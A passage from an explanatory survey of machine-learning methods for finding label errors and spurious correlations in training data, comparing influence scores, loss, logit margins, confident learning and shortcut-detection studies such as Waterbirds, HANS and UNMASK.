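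| Training email | p | xᵀH⁻¹x | Self-influence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, right label | 0.95 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Borderline, right label | 0.60 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Typical, wrong label | 0.10 | 1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| Unusual, wrong label | 0.70 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Unusual, right label | 0.60 | 6 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

The model has partly memorised the unusual email with the wrong label, so that email has a lower loss than the borderline email. Self-influence works better than loss here because it ranks the unusual email well above the borderline one. However, it also ranks an unusual email with the right label at the top of the list.

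Sometimes the data isn't enough to tell which labels are wrong. George, Nodet and colleagues point out in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) that if nearly all of many similar examples have the same label, a different label among them is probably an error. If there are only a few similar examples and their labels differ, the odd one could be either mislabelled or a rare case. This matters because rare cases can provide most of the information about an underrepresented group.

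It can be unclear what counts as a label error. For example, if 99% of similar inputs belong to one class and 1% to another, it is not obvious whether the less common label is wrong. George and colleagues call a label wrong when its true probability falls below a chosen threshold, but acknowledge that this definition may not suit work on fairness.

### The Enron test and four ways to use influence

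"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" (2017), which brought influence functions to neural networks, tested whether self-influence could help find wrong labels. The test used a logistic regression trained on the words in 4,147 emails from the Enron spam dataset, with a random 10% of the labels flipped. A simulated reviewer worked down a ranking of the emails and corrected every wrong label. The reviewer needed fewer checks to repair the dataset when the emails were ranked by self-influence than when they were ranked by loss or checked at random. This result held over 40 repeats with different flipped labels.

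This was a favourable test because the model's loss has a single minimum, which makes the influence formula fairly accurate, and because each random error conflicts with many correct examples.

Myrtakis and colleagues tested harder faults and compared self-influence with three other signals. They computed all the scores with TracIn, so the signals differed only in how they combined those scores. The other three signals use a validation set, a separate set of examples whose labels the researchers assume are correct.

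| Signal | How it scores a training example |
|---|---|
| Self-influence | Its effect on its own loss |
| Marginal influence | The sum of its effects on the validation examples, with their signs |
| Average absolute influence | The average size of those effects, ignoring their signs |
| GD-class | The sum of its effects on each class separately, keeping the lowest sum |

The experiments used a tenth of each of six datasets, three of images and three tabular, with five random seeds. In the main comparison, 10% of the training examples had a planted fault. Self-influence was the best signal for uniform label noise, both in networks trained from scratch on tabular data and in pretrained image models.

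The method did worse when there were fewer label errors. One reason is that the number of high-scoring correct examples stays about the same. Suppose 100 unusual but correct examples in a set of 10,000 always score near the top. If 1,000 labels are wrong and a team checks the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, the unusual ones take up at most a tenth of the list. If 100 labels are wrong and the team checks only the top 100, the unusual examples could fill the list. This is a practical problem because carefully built datasets often have low error rates.

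Self-influence also did much worse when only one class had wrong labels, especially in networks trained from scratch. This may be partly because the test had fewer errors, but the errors probably also masked one another, as repeated mistakes do in leave-one-out retraining.

None of the four signals reliably found anomalous inputs. In one test, Myrtakis and colleagues added clothing images to a set of digit images and labelled all the clothing images as the same digit. The network learned to classify the clothing images with 100% accuracy because they resembled one another and had the same label. The signals also failed to find images with altered brightness or added stripes.

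More surprisingly, self-influence found the examples of a rare class in only one of the three tables, the one with two classes, even though the models got almost all of these examples wrong. In the other two tables, its F1 score was close to zero. Scores from single epochs (passes through the training data) worked better. In the first epoch, self-influence found every rare-class example in one of these two tables and had an F1 score of about 0.6 in the other.

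Early scores may therefore help find rare groups, but these examples are false alarms in a search for wrong labels, because their labels were correct.

### When helpful and harmful effects cancel

Marginal influence was the worst of the four signals because effects with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose a cat labelled "dog" raises the loss on ten validation cats by 0.4 each and lowers the loss on ten validation dogs by the same amount. The sum is zero, the same as for an example with no effect. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.4, but a correctly labelled example with equally large helpful effects would get the same score.

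Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, avoid this problem by treating each class separately. They first examined why influence scores between examples of different classes are so noisy. As with InfEmbed, the last-layer score multiplies the similarity of the examples' internal features by the similarity of the model's errors on them. If the examples have the same label, the error similarity is positive, so the score's sign depends only on the features. If their labels differ, either factor can be positive or negative, and a small change can reverse the score's sign.

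For film reviews from IMDB, scores between correct positive and correct negative reviews clustered tightly around zero and were equally likely to be helpful or harmful. Scores between reviews of the same class were almost always helpful.

A wrong label therefore shows up mainly in its effect on the example's true class. Since that class is unknown, the method computes the example's average effect on each class in a small reference set and keeps the most harmful average. It would then rank the mislabelled cat by its harmful effect on the cat class, regardless of its effect on the dog class.

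Nguyen and colleagues tested the class-based rule on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, after randomly changing 20% of the labels. It improved influence functions, TracIn and the gradient dot product, but not gradient cosine similarity. Cosine similarity already removes much of the noise, but it also removes the gradient lengths, which help to identify errors.

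The class-based rule was most useful when the reference set also contained wrong labels. With the plain dot product, 75% of the examples in the top 5% of the ranking were mislabelled, but only 34% of those in the top 20%. With the class-based rule, the figures were 74% and 64%. The top 20% contains as many examples as there were errors, so ranking by the class-based rule put 64% of all errors in it. Ten reference examples per class worked about as well as 1,000.

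The gain varied by category in a second task, finding wrong tags on the names of people, places and organisations in news text. The class-based rule found 3,614 wrong tags in the "miscellaneous" category, compared with 2,584 for the plain dot product. The difference was much smaller for place tags, where the class-based rule found 3,949 wrong tags and the dot product found 3,888. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some tag changes are harder to spot because a person's name can plausibly be the name of an organisation, while the reverse is less likely.

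In the comparison by Myrtakis and colleagues, the class-based signal did not outperform self-influence. This does not contradict the results on text, where the class-based signal was mainly compared with averages over all classes. Self-influence also needs no reference set, so it is more convenient for finding scattered errors.

Whichever signal a team chooses, the approximation used to compute it can greatly affect how well it finds label errors. Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on four tasks with 20% of the labels flipped and ranked the training texts by their influence on the validation loss. On a detection score with a maximum of 1, uncompressed influence functions reached 0.79 to 0.83, while the LiSSA approximation reached 0.50 to 0.67. On one task, three ways of compressing the gradients raised the score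 from 0.80 to about 0.93, even though compression makes the approximation less exact.

### Errors concentrated in one group

Random errors are a poor model of labelling bias, which often pushes labels in a consistent direction. Jørgensen and colleagues took a training set of 5,842 4s and 5,949 9s and relabelled 20% of the 9s as "4". They used each training image's average influence on the misclassified test images instead of its self-influence.

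At a threshold of 0.5, the scores identified almost 90% of the relabelled images and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the others. That is roughly 1,070 correct detections and 40 false alarms, a precision of about 96%. For one 9 that the model misclassified, the ten most harmful training images were all 9s that the researchers had relabelled, and the ten most helpful were correctly labelled 9s.

This result is much better than what self-influence achieved on errors in a single class, although the datasets and models were different. Averaging over mistakes probably helped. Most of the errors in the training set pushed the model towards reading 9s as 4s, so their effects on misread 9s would add up instead of cancelling.

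But the method needs correct test labels. If the same annotators had labelled the test set, some of its 9s would also be labelled "4". The model's biased predictions on those images would then count as correct and be left out of the average. The researchers also knew which images they had relabelled, so they could see that 0.5 was a good threshold. A team that didn't know its error rate would have to choose a threshold without that information.

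The results were much weaker on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a ResNet18 image network to detect fluid around the lungs and changed 20% of the positive labels to negative. The mislabelled images still tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled images had high scores too.

For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had altered labels. Jørgensen and colleagues consider this significant because it is more than chance would suggest, but it is weak evidence. Even if a fifth of the training images had altered labels, a random list of ten would contain three or more of them about 32% of the time. The true share was smaller because only positive labels changed, so the result is somewhat less likely to be luck. Some of the other harmful images had odd patterns or artefacts, so a reviewer might still have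 wanted to see them.

The researchers suggest that the network had too little data to learn the structure of the X-rays properly. They also computed the Hessian only for the last layer, which may have made the scores less reliable.

### Detectors that use no influence scores

Many methods for finding wrong labels need only the model's outputs. The simplest ranks examples by their loss at the end of training. Its main weakness is that a network can eventually memorise a wrong label, and the loss on that example is then low.

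Another option is the logit margin. Logits are the raw scores that a network gives to each class before it converts them to probabilities. The margin is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the example's label, so a positive margin means the model prefers a different class. (This reverses the order used earlier for datamodels, so that high values are suspicious.)

The margin can distinguish examples that have the same loss. Suppose the model gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.2 for two images. For the first image, it gives "dog" 0.75. For the second, it spreads the remaining 0.8 evenly over nine other classes. The loss is 1.61 for both, but the margin is +1.3 for the first and −0.8 for the second. The first image is much more likely to be a mislabelled dog.

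Many detectors average the loss or margin over all epochs because networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. A wrong label therefore usually conflicts with the model's predictions early in training, even if the model fits it later.

Confident learning, from *Confident Learning* (2019), estimates how many labels of each kind are wrong as well as which ones. It usually works as follows:

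1. Split the training set into parts, and predict the class of each example with a model that did not train on its part.
2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over the examples with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. If an example's probability for some class exceeds the threshold, treat that as its likely true class. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable.
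4. Count how many examples have each combination of label and likely true class, and scale the counts to match the size of the dataset.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for "dog" and 0.6 for "coyote". An image labelled "coyote" with a probability of 0.92 for "dog" counts as a mislabelled dog. At 0.7 it would not count, even though the model would still predict "dog". Separate thresholds compensate for a model that is generally more confident about some classes than others.

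The counts give a team an estimate of the number of errors, but the team still has to choose which examples to check. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes two common rules. One selects the examples in each class with the lowest probability for their assigned label, and the other selects those where the probability of another class exceeds that of the assigned label by the most.

Neighbour agreement compares an example's label with the labels of similar examples. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) describes a version that measures similarity in a network's internal representation and gives more weight to closer neighbours. If a photograph is labelled "dog" but eight of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled "cat", its label is suspect. By contrast, detectors that track the loss, margin or self-influence through training need a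 complete training run for each new task.

### How many errors these detectors miss

The benchmark by Pickler and colleagues compares the loss, the margin, confident learning and several variants. For each method, the number of examples inspected equals the number of wrong labels. The most consistent method averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs and then computes the margin from their logarithms. The table compares this method with the loss at the end of training and with a version of confident learning that selects the least probable labels in each class. The last column gives the share of errors that checking at random would miss.

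| Dataset and type of error | Labels wrong | Averaged margin | Final loss | Confident learning | Random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, planted, uniform | 20% | 7% | 9% | 9% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, planted, swapped pairs | 20% | 6% | 13% | 33% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100, planted, swapped pairs | 20% | 18% | 49% | 63% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10N, human, majority labels | 9% | 23% | 34% | 37% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10N, human, worst labels | 40% | 13% | 16% | 17% | 60% |
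| Clothing1M, natural | 38% | 28% | 32% | 38% | 62% |
| Food-101N, natural | 19% | 35% | 44% | 45% | 81% |

CIFAR-10N contains the same photographs as CIFAR-10, but three crowd workers relabelled each image. One version uses the majority answer, and another uses a wrong answer if any of the three gave one. The averaged margin missed a larger share of the errors in the majority version, although that version has far fewer errors. A majority vote removes many careless mistakes, so the remaining errors are probably on images that are hard for both people and models. The inspection budget is also smaller because there are fewer errors.

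Even so, inspection would clean these datasets considerably. In the majority version of CIFAR-10N, a team that checked about 4,500 images would find about 3,450 of the 4,500 errors. Correcting these would reduce the share of wrong labels from 9% to 2.1%. In Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs, the share would fall from 38% to about 11%.

Clothing1M also shows how natural errors can make a detector fail. In the subset that Pickler and colleagues used, one class had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones. A network trained on these labels could learn the wrong ones as the normal pattern and treat the correct ones as exceptions.

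The averaged margin also did well on most tables, but its results varied widely between them. With 20% uniform planted errors, it missed 0.2% of the errors in a table of mushrooms and 31% in a table of fetal heart recordings.

Confident learning did worse than the margin in nearly all the tests. Confident learning can also determine how many examples to flag, so Pickler and colleagues compared the methods at that number too, and the averaged margin still missed fewer errors. Predicting each example's label with a model that had not trained on it did not consistently help. Each of those models has less training data, and some may be more confident than others, which would make their scores hard to compare. They did help in a few cases where the network had memorised many wrong labels.

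Tuning the averaged margin was not worth much effort. Even with known answers for a tenth of the training set, choosing the best epochs to average reduced the share of missed errors in the majority version of CIFAR-10N by only about one percentage point. A team would do better to spend that time checking flagged examples.

The benchmark did not include influence scores or neighbour agreement, so it cannot show whether either would have missed fewer errors.

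### Comparisons that include influence scores

George and colleagues compared ten detectors, including self-influence, TracIn, the loss, the margin and confident learning. They used 19 text and tabular datasets and trained about three million models. They planted uniform errors and also used labels from imperfect rules of thumb, which they consider more realistic. In a set of YouTube comments, for example, the rules mislabelled 4% of the comments in one class and 22% in the other.

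The best detector varied between datasets, and the detectors' results overlapped a great deal. The most consistent was AGRA, which flags an example when the example's gradient points away from the average gradient of a batch of other examples. AGRA is similar to gradient cosine similarity, and it beat self-influence even though it ignores the lengths of the gradients. George and colleagues did not tune every method carefully, so some may do better than these results suggest.

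A detector's results on uniform errors did not predict its results on the errors that the rules made, which is a serious problem for anyone choosing a detector from tests like the Enron one. Detectors generally did better on datasets where the underlying model classified well, and detection worked better with linear models than with boosted decision trees.

Other studies have tested influence methods on human labelling errors. *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (2024) introduces a method that flags training examples with unusual gradients, for instance very long ones. The method needs no Hessian. In one test it identified mislabelled outliers with 96% to 98% accuracy, compared with 90% for influence functions with an exact Hessian and 82% for three methods designed to correct noisy labels. Using it to remove 5% of the training data also gave the best test accuracy on the majority version of CIFAR-10N.

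*Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (2024) likewise removes 5% of the examples in CIFAR-10N and measures the accuracy of the retrained model. This is a useful test of removal but a poor measure of recall. Removing 5% of the data can eliminate at most 55% of the errors when 9% of the labels are wrong, and at most an eighth when 40% are wrong. A method could do well on this test by finding the most damaging errors and still miss most of the others.

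These results suggest that gradients contain useful information about natural label errors, but they do not show that self-influence finds more of these errors than the averaged margin, which takes much less computation. The margin is therefore a better starting point for a team that only wants to clean labels, while influence scores are more useful if the team also wants to know which predictions a wrong label affects.

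### How often people agree with the flags

Precision equals recall at the benchmark's budget, so 77% of the examples that the averaged margin flagged in CIFAR-10N with majority labels were mislabelled. The figures were 72% for Clothing1M and 65% for Food-101N, a set of food photographs.

False alarms are likely to be more common in carefully built datasets. Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to flag possible label errors, and crowd workers confirmed only 51% of the flags. The test sets they checked had far fewer errors than Clothing1M, so there were fewer real errors to find among the unusual and ambiguous examples.

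False alarms do little harm if a person checks each flagged example. If a team deletes flagged examples automatically, a precision of 51% means that about half of the deleted examples may have had acceptable labels.

### Removing examples or changing their labels

Deleting a correctly labelled example does little harm if there are many others like it, but it can do real damage where similar examples are scarce. George and colleagues found that detectors usually removed a larger share of examples from minority classes, which made the classes less balanced. Filtering each class separately made little difference to the final model on most of their datasets.

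Deciding how much to delete is also hard. George and colleagues chose the amount by testing the retrained models on a validation set. When the validation labels were clean, deleting suspect examples usually improved the final model. When they contained the same kinds of errors as the training set, deletion didn't improve the model, and the best choice often appeared to be to delete nothing, because models that had learned the errors looked accurate. George and colleagues suggest that training on clean labels may be a better use of them than choosing how much to delete.

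Correcting labels instead of removing examples keeps the inputs and does less damage when a correct label is flagged, because a reviewer can leave it alone. On most datasets in the same benchmark, correcting the 10% of labels that a detector scored as least reliable improved the final model more than correcting a random 10%.

RDIA is a method that uses influence scores to change labels automatically. It looks for training examples that raise the validation loss and estimates what would happen if they had a different label. Changing a label from y to y′ is equivalent to removing the example with label y and adding it again with label y′. If I is the influence on the validation loss and there are n training examples, the estimated change in that loss is

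[I(x, y′) − I(x, y)] / n

In two-class logistic regression, the advantage of relabelling a mislabelled example over deleting it should grow with the probability the model gives the wrong label. Deleting an example removes a push on the parameters proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of its current label. Relabelling it also adds a push proportional to p in the opposite direction, so the two changes sum to 1 whatever the value of p. If the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.1, deletion achieves 0.9 of the effect of relabelling. If the model has partly memorised the wrong label and gives it 0.7, deletion achieves only 0.3.

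According to *InfFeed* (2024), the RDIA experiments covered ten datasets, from small medical tables to MNIST and CIFAR-10. A review by appliedAI describes the results on four datasets with increasing amounts of planted label noise. RDIA did better than training on all the data, relabelling at random, or deleting every example that harmed the validation loss, and it continued to do well when a large share of the labels were wrong.

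appliedAI is not surprised by this result, because RDIA uses the validation labels to correct the training labels. The comparison with ordinary training is therefore somewhat generous to RDIA, since ordinary training does not use that information. The method also depends on the validation set being representative. If a rare group is missing from it, RDIA may change that group's correct labels to match the majority. Interactive label cleaning reduces this risk by asking a person about suspicious labels before changing them.

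Relabelling also works only if one of the available labels is right. A picture of a shoe in a set of handwritten digits belongs to none of the ten classes, so the only sensible correction is to delete it.

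## Finding spurious correlations through the examples a model relies on

A person can often confirm a wrong label by looking at a single training example, but a spurious correlation is visible only across many examples. To find one, they have to notice a feature the examples share, decide that it should not matter for the task, and check that the model relies on it. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

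### What the list should look like

Researchers often study shortcuts with Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds. Its creators placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds, as *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) describes. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. A model can therefore do well on the training set by using only the background.

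Suppose a logistic regression does that and mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird. The table shows how each group of training images would affect this prediction. It uses AIDE's four kinds of example and the group sizes from *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026).

| Training images | Number | Effect on the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | Support |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | Support by contrast |
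| Landbirds on water | 184 | Oppose |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | Oppose by contrast |

Training images that follow the shortcut support the mistake, and the exceptions oppose it. The opposing images are better evidence that the model relies on the background. Only 5% of landbirds have water behind them, so ten opposing landbirds on water would be very unlikely if the model ignored the background. The supporting images would show waterbirds of many species, all on water, but this is weak evidence because nearly all waterbirds in the training set are on water anyway.

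The exceptions also get much larger scores. If the background is coded as +1 or −1 and the coefficients are not penalized, the training gradients cancel at the minimum, so the factors 1 − p have the same total for the 240 exceptions as for the 4,555 images that follow the shortcut. The average factor is therefore 19 times as large for the exceptions. A list ranked by absolute score may contain few of the images from which the model learned the shortcut.

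### Exceptions that look like wrong labels

Exceptions to a spurious correlation, like wrong labels, contradict what the model has learned, so Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to find them with self-influence in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*. On Waterbirds and three other image datasets, they flagged as many images as there were exceptions, and usually fewer than 25% of the flagged images were exceptions. That can still be much better than chance, because exceptions made up as little as 0.5% of some training sets.

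A seagull photographed in a desert still looks like a seagull, whereas a mislabelled photograph doesn't look like the class on its label. The desert photograph therefore stops standing out once the model has learned something about seagulls as well as about the sea.

Networks tend to learn the shortcut first, so Jung and colleagues computed self-influence after only five epochs, using a loss that favours easy examples, which raised precision. In a set of faces where most young people were women and most old people were men, clear exceptions, such as boys and very old women, scored highest. Someone reading that list could guess the shortcut. But a team that treated high self-influence as a sign of label noise and deleted those faces would make the problem worse, because training on them makes the model less likely to use gender.

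### Testing whether a model relies on word overlap

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tested whether influential examples could reveal shortcuts in text classifiers. They fine-tuned the language model BERT on two tasks, with 10,000 training examples each. The first was to tell positive from negative film reviews. The second was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise).

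For each test case, they first deleted a tenth of the training set and retrained the model with five different seeds. Deleting the examples that most supported a prediction lowered the model's confidence in it by 6.0 percentage points for sentiment and 11.6 for inference. Random deletion lowered it by 1.7 points for sentiment and raised it by 0.1 for inference. The scores were therefore informative about groups of 1,000 examples, but a reader looks at perhaps ten.

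Han and colleagues then compared influence functions with word highlighting, which scores each word in the test case by how strongly it affects the prediction. They removed one word at a time and recomputed the influence scores. If the two methods agree, removing the word that most supports the prediction should change the list of influential examples the most. The table shows how much of the top 0.1% of that list stayed the same.

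| Word removed | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supporting | 65% | 46% |
| Median | 84% | 79% |
| Most opposing | 76% | 33% |

The two methods agreed for sentiment analysis but not for natural language inference. The disagreement does not show which one was right, but highlighting has a weakness for inference because the answer depends on how two sentences relate, which separate word scores cannot easily express.

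The main test concerned word overlap. Earlier research had suggested that inference models tend to predict that a hypothesis follows from a premise when it repeats the premise's words. The HANS test set was designed to expose this, using sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the hypothesis follows in only half the cases. Han and colleagues used 30 of these pairs. For a pair about a secretary encouraging a manager, the top supporting example was "Because you're having fun" paired with an identical sentence, which has complete word overlap but an unrelated topic.

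To measure this pattern, Han and colleagues fitted a curve relating each training example's word overlap to its influence score:

overlap ≈ a + b × score + c × score²

A positive c means that overlap is higher among both strongly supporting and strongly opposing examples, which makes sense because exceptions to a shortcut should oppose the prediction. The scores are standardised, so if overlap runs from 0 to 1 and c is 0.0033, an example whose score is five standard deviations from the average has about 0.08 more overlap than an average one, ignoring the b term.

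| Test cases | c for word overlap |
|---|---|
| HANS, model predicts "follows" | 0.00328 |
| HANS, model predicts "does not follow" | 0.00330 |
| Ordinary sentence pairs | 0.00065 |
| HANS pairs labelled "follows", before adding "not" | 0.00305 |
| The same pairs with "not" in the hypothesis | 0.00053 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the model detects overlap even when it predicts "does not follow", and that negation competes with overlap as a cue. A simpler possibility is that c mostly reflects how much overlap the test case has. Whatever the model predicted, c was high for HANS, where overlap is complete, and low for ordinary pairs. Adding "not" also reduced the overlap. In their example, "saw" became "did not see", so only four of the seven words in the hypothesis matched the premise. The results fit a model that uses overlap, but they also fit scores that simply pick out training pairs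 similar to the test pair.

The test also required a lot of prior knowledge. Han and colleagues knew which shortcut to look for, had a test set that exposed it, and could calculate the overlap for every training example. They suggest checking a longer list of suspected features in the same way, which would still require someone to write the list.

### Which scores reveal the overlap

In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021), Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues repeated the overlap test with several kinds of score. They trained a similar BERT model and selected HANS pairs for which it wrongly predicted "follows". The table gives the average word overlap in the ten highest-ranked training examples.

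| Method | Word overlap |
|---|---|
| Random examples | 40% |
| Influence functions | 44% |
| Gradient dot product | 44% |
| Representer points | 35% |
| Relative influence | 56% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 56% |
| Nearest neighbours in BERT's representation | 57% |
| Nearest neighbours in a general sentence model | 41% |

Ordinary influence functions barely beat random selection, probably because the same high-loss examples dominated many of the lists. Methods that correct for gradient size did much better, but so did a nearest-neighbour search that ignores labels and takes a fraction of the time.

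The methods ranked differently in a removal test on ordinary sentence pairs. Deleting the 500 examples ranked highest by gradient dot product lowered the predicted probability by 0.45, compared with 0.41 for influence functions and 0.31 for the best nearest-neighbour search. The examples with the largest effect on a prediction were not the ones that best displayed the shortcut. It therefore makes sense to look for shortcuts in the examples ranked highest by relative influence or gradient cosine similarity, even if another score better predicts the effect of removal.

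### Highlighting the shared feature

Even with a good list of examples, the reader still has to work out what they share. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with training-feature attribution, which highlights the parts of a training example that make it influential. One version takes the gradient of the influence score with respect to the example's words, much as Koh and Liang did with the features of the four children. To find a recurring word, the researchers take the most important word from each of the highest- and lowest-scoring training examples and count how often each word appears.

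One test used film reviews from IMDB, some of which contain a rating such as "8/10". A model should judge sentiment from the text, but replacing the ratings with ones that contradicted the review changed 38% of the predictions. Combining relative influence with highlighting put a rating among the top five words for 98% of test reviews. Highlighting the test review alone did so for at most 78%. Using influential examples but giving every word in them equal importance never put a rating in the top five.

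The combination was less successful for overlap on HANS. With relative influence, the top word in the training example appeared in both sentences 38% of the time, compared with 17% for a random word. Using nearest neighbours instead raised this to 72%. Highlighting helped in both cases, but influence scores were not always the best way to choose examples.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that nobody had reported. In a dataset of offensive tweets, they saw nothing unusual when they read the influential examples, but training-feature attribution highlighted "@", "!", "you", "is", "white" and "trash". Masking "white" changed the prediction for 33% of the tweets that contained it, and masking "!" changed 8%, compared with 2% for a random word. The exclamation mark is a plausible shortcut. "White" and "trash" are harder to judge because together they form an insult, which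 may be a legitimate signal that a tweet is offensive.

In a user study, nine graduate students tried to identify planted shortcuts, such as first names that appeared only in positive reviews. Their accuracy was 4% with influential examples alone, 32% with highlighted test reviews, and 47% with highlighted training examples. They could type in new reviews to check their guesses, but most gave up early when they had only the influential examples.

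Images present the same difficulty, and highlighting can help there too. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training photographs of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without a square for cows. Grad-CAM, a standard method for highlighting image regions, marked the sheep in a misclassified photograph, but it could not have marked the cause of the error, which was the absence of a square.

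The most influential training images were sheep with red squares. Bacha and George calculated how changing each pixel of those images would affect the gradient cosine similarity. The resulting map highlighted the square, though a bright square in a fixed corner is easy to find. A map like this could have helped in the earlier experiment with bone X-rays, where readers had to notice the planted mark themselves.

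A program can also suggest a name for what the examples share. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) isolate the parts of recordings that explain a classifier's decisions, generate captions for them, and have a language model extract the recurring concepts. They found a classifier that used laughter to predict applause. The method starts from the recordings being classified, so it does not trace the shortcut to training examples, but the same captioning step could work on a list of influential training examples.

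### Does the model use what the examples share?

Han and colleagues warn that finding a feature in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model uses it. The feature may simply be common. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report that 88.5% of the sentence pairs labelled "follows" in a sample of inference data share more than two words. If ten pairs with that label were chosen at random, every pair would share more than two words about 29% of the time. Readers should therefore compare the influential examples with random examples that have the same labels.

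Examples may also appear in a list because the network represents them as similar to the image being explained. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show pairs of Waterbirds images that a network represents as similar mainly because of their backgrounds, although the birds look quite different. They found the same with CLIP, a general model of images and text. If the list for a bird on water contains mostly birds on water, the network represents the background but may not use it to choose the class.

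A change to the feature itself is a much better test. For Waterbirds, an investigator could move the same bird from water to land and see whether the prediction changes. This needs two controls:

- An equally large edit to something irrelevant, to show that the prediction does not change after just any edit. The random words that Pezeshkpour and colleagues masked served this purpose.
- A second model trained in the same way on data where half of each class has each background. If moving the bird changes the first model's prediction but not the second's, the correlation in the training data is responsible.

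*ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar design. It uses datamodels to find groups of test images for which models trained with two different methods rely on different training examples. A person looks at each group, guesses which feature the images share, and adds that feature to other images. Both kinds of model then classify the edited images, so each serves as a control for the other.

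One study compared networks trained from scratch on the Waterbirds dataset with networks first pretrained on ImageNet, looking for groups of training images that the two kinds of network used differently. One group contained yellow landbirds. Adding a small yellow square to test images raised the probability of "landbird" by 12 percentage points in the networks trained from scratch and lowered it slightly in the pretrained ones. Another group had human faces in the background, and adding a face raised the probability by up to 4 points in the pretrained networks but had no clear effect in the others. Nobody had planted these shortcuts, so this is some of the better evidence that examining training examples can reveal naturally occurring faults. But the method finds only features that the two kinds of network use differently, so it could miss a shortcut they share.

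Looking at training examples was especially useful in a comparison on CIFAR-10. One group contained two-coloured dogs, but the images were too small for the researchers to see what they had in common. The datamodels pointed to black-and-white training images from other classes, which suggested that the texture mattered. Adding a black-and-white patch then raised one kind of network's confidence in "dog" by 14 points and the other's by 9. The smaller gap suggests that both used the texture to some extent.

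### Searching for shortcuts without influence scores

Ravuru and Srivastava's method, also called UNMASK, starts with guessed patterns instead of influential examples. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method uses statistical tests to keep the patterns that correlate with a particular label, then repeats the check on separate data. For the inference task, these tests reduced 625 candidates to ten.

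The next step tests whether a classifier uses each pattern. One language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program then confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls reliably, the pattern counts as a shortcut. In a manual check of 100 rewritten texts, 94 kept the correct label.

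BERT used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a related model, used six. Removing an overlap of more than two words lowered BERT's probability of "follows" by about 15 points. This result is much stronger evidence for the overlap shortcut than the curves Han and colleagues fitted. The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label failed the test in both models, but with only 27 texts, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

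The rewriting does not seem to lower the probabilities by itself. In film reviews, words such as "superb" were strongly linked to positive labels, but replacing them while keeping the sentiment changed the predictions by less than one point on average. Removing one pattern can still change other properties of a text, and UNMASK often removes several patterns together, so the measured effect may overstate the importance of any one pattern.

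Using the patterns to reduce BERT's reliance on shortcuts also raised its accuracy on HANS from 52% to 65%. But UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can recognise, which excludes topic, style and most of what a photograph shows.

Kumar's perturbation sensitivity finds exceptions in image data without identifying the shortcut. It blurs each training image and flags it if the network's prediction changes. The idea is that the network classifies most images with a general rule that still works after blurring, but has memorised fine details of the exceptions. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, compared with 7% of landbirds on land and 4% of waterbirds on water. Recall was 70% and precision was 37%.

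Kumar then retrained the network so that flagged and unflagged images of each class had equal weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, about four-fifths of the gain achieved when the true groups were known (85.8%). The method took two passes through the network per image and one extra training run. Kumar used only one dataset and one seed, and did not test other amounts of blur. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) also avoid group labels. They look for examples that lie closer to the centre of another class than to their own, and report an average gain of about 20% in worst-group accuracy across five image and text datasets.

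Neither Ravuru and Srivastava nor Kumar compared their method with influence scores. The most direct evidence on the benefit of reading examples comes from the two studies by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, in which unhighlighted examples did poorly and nearest neighbours often matched influence scores. For text, a method like UNMASK is therefore a better starting point if a program could recognise the suspected patterns. Training examples are more useful when the feature is missing from the misclassified case, as with the red square, or when nobody has thought of it yet.

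A person can also inspect examples after an automatic search has flagged them. By Kumar's figures, about half of the flagged waterbirds appear against land, compared with 5% of all waterbirds. Someone who compared the flagged and unflagged waterbirds side by side would probably notice this difference and then know which photographs to collect.

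## Tracing unequal treatment of groups to parts of the training data

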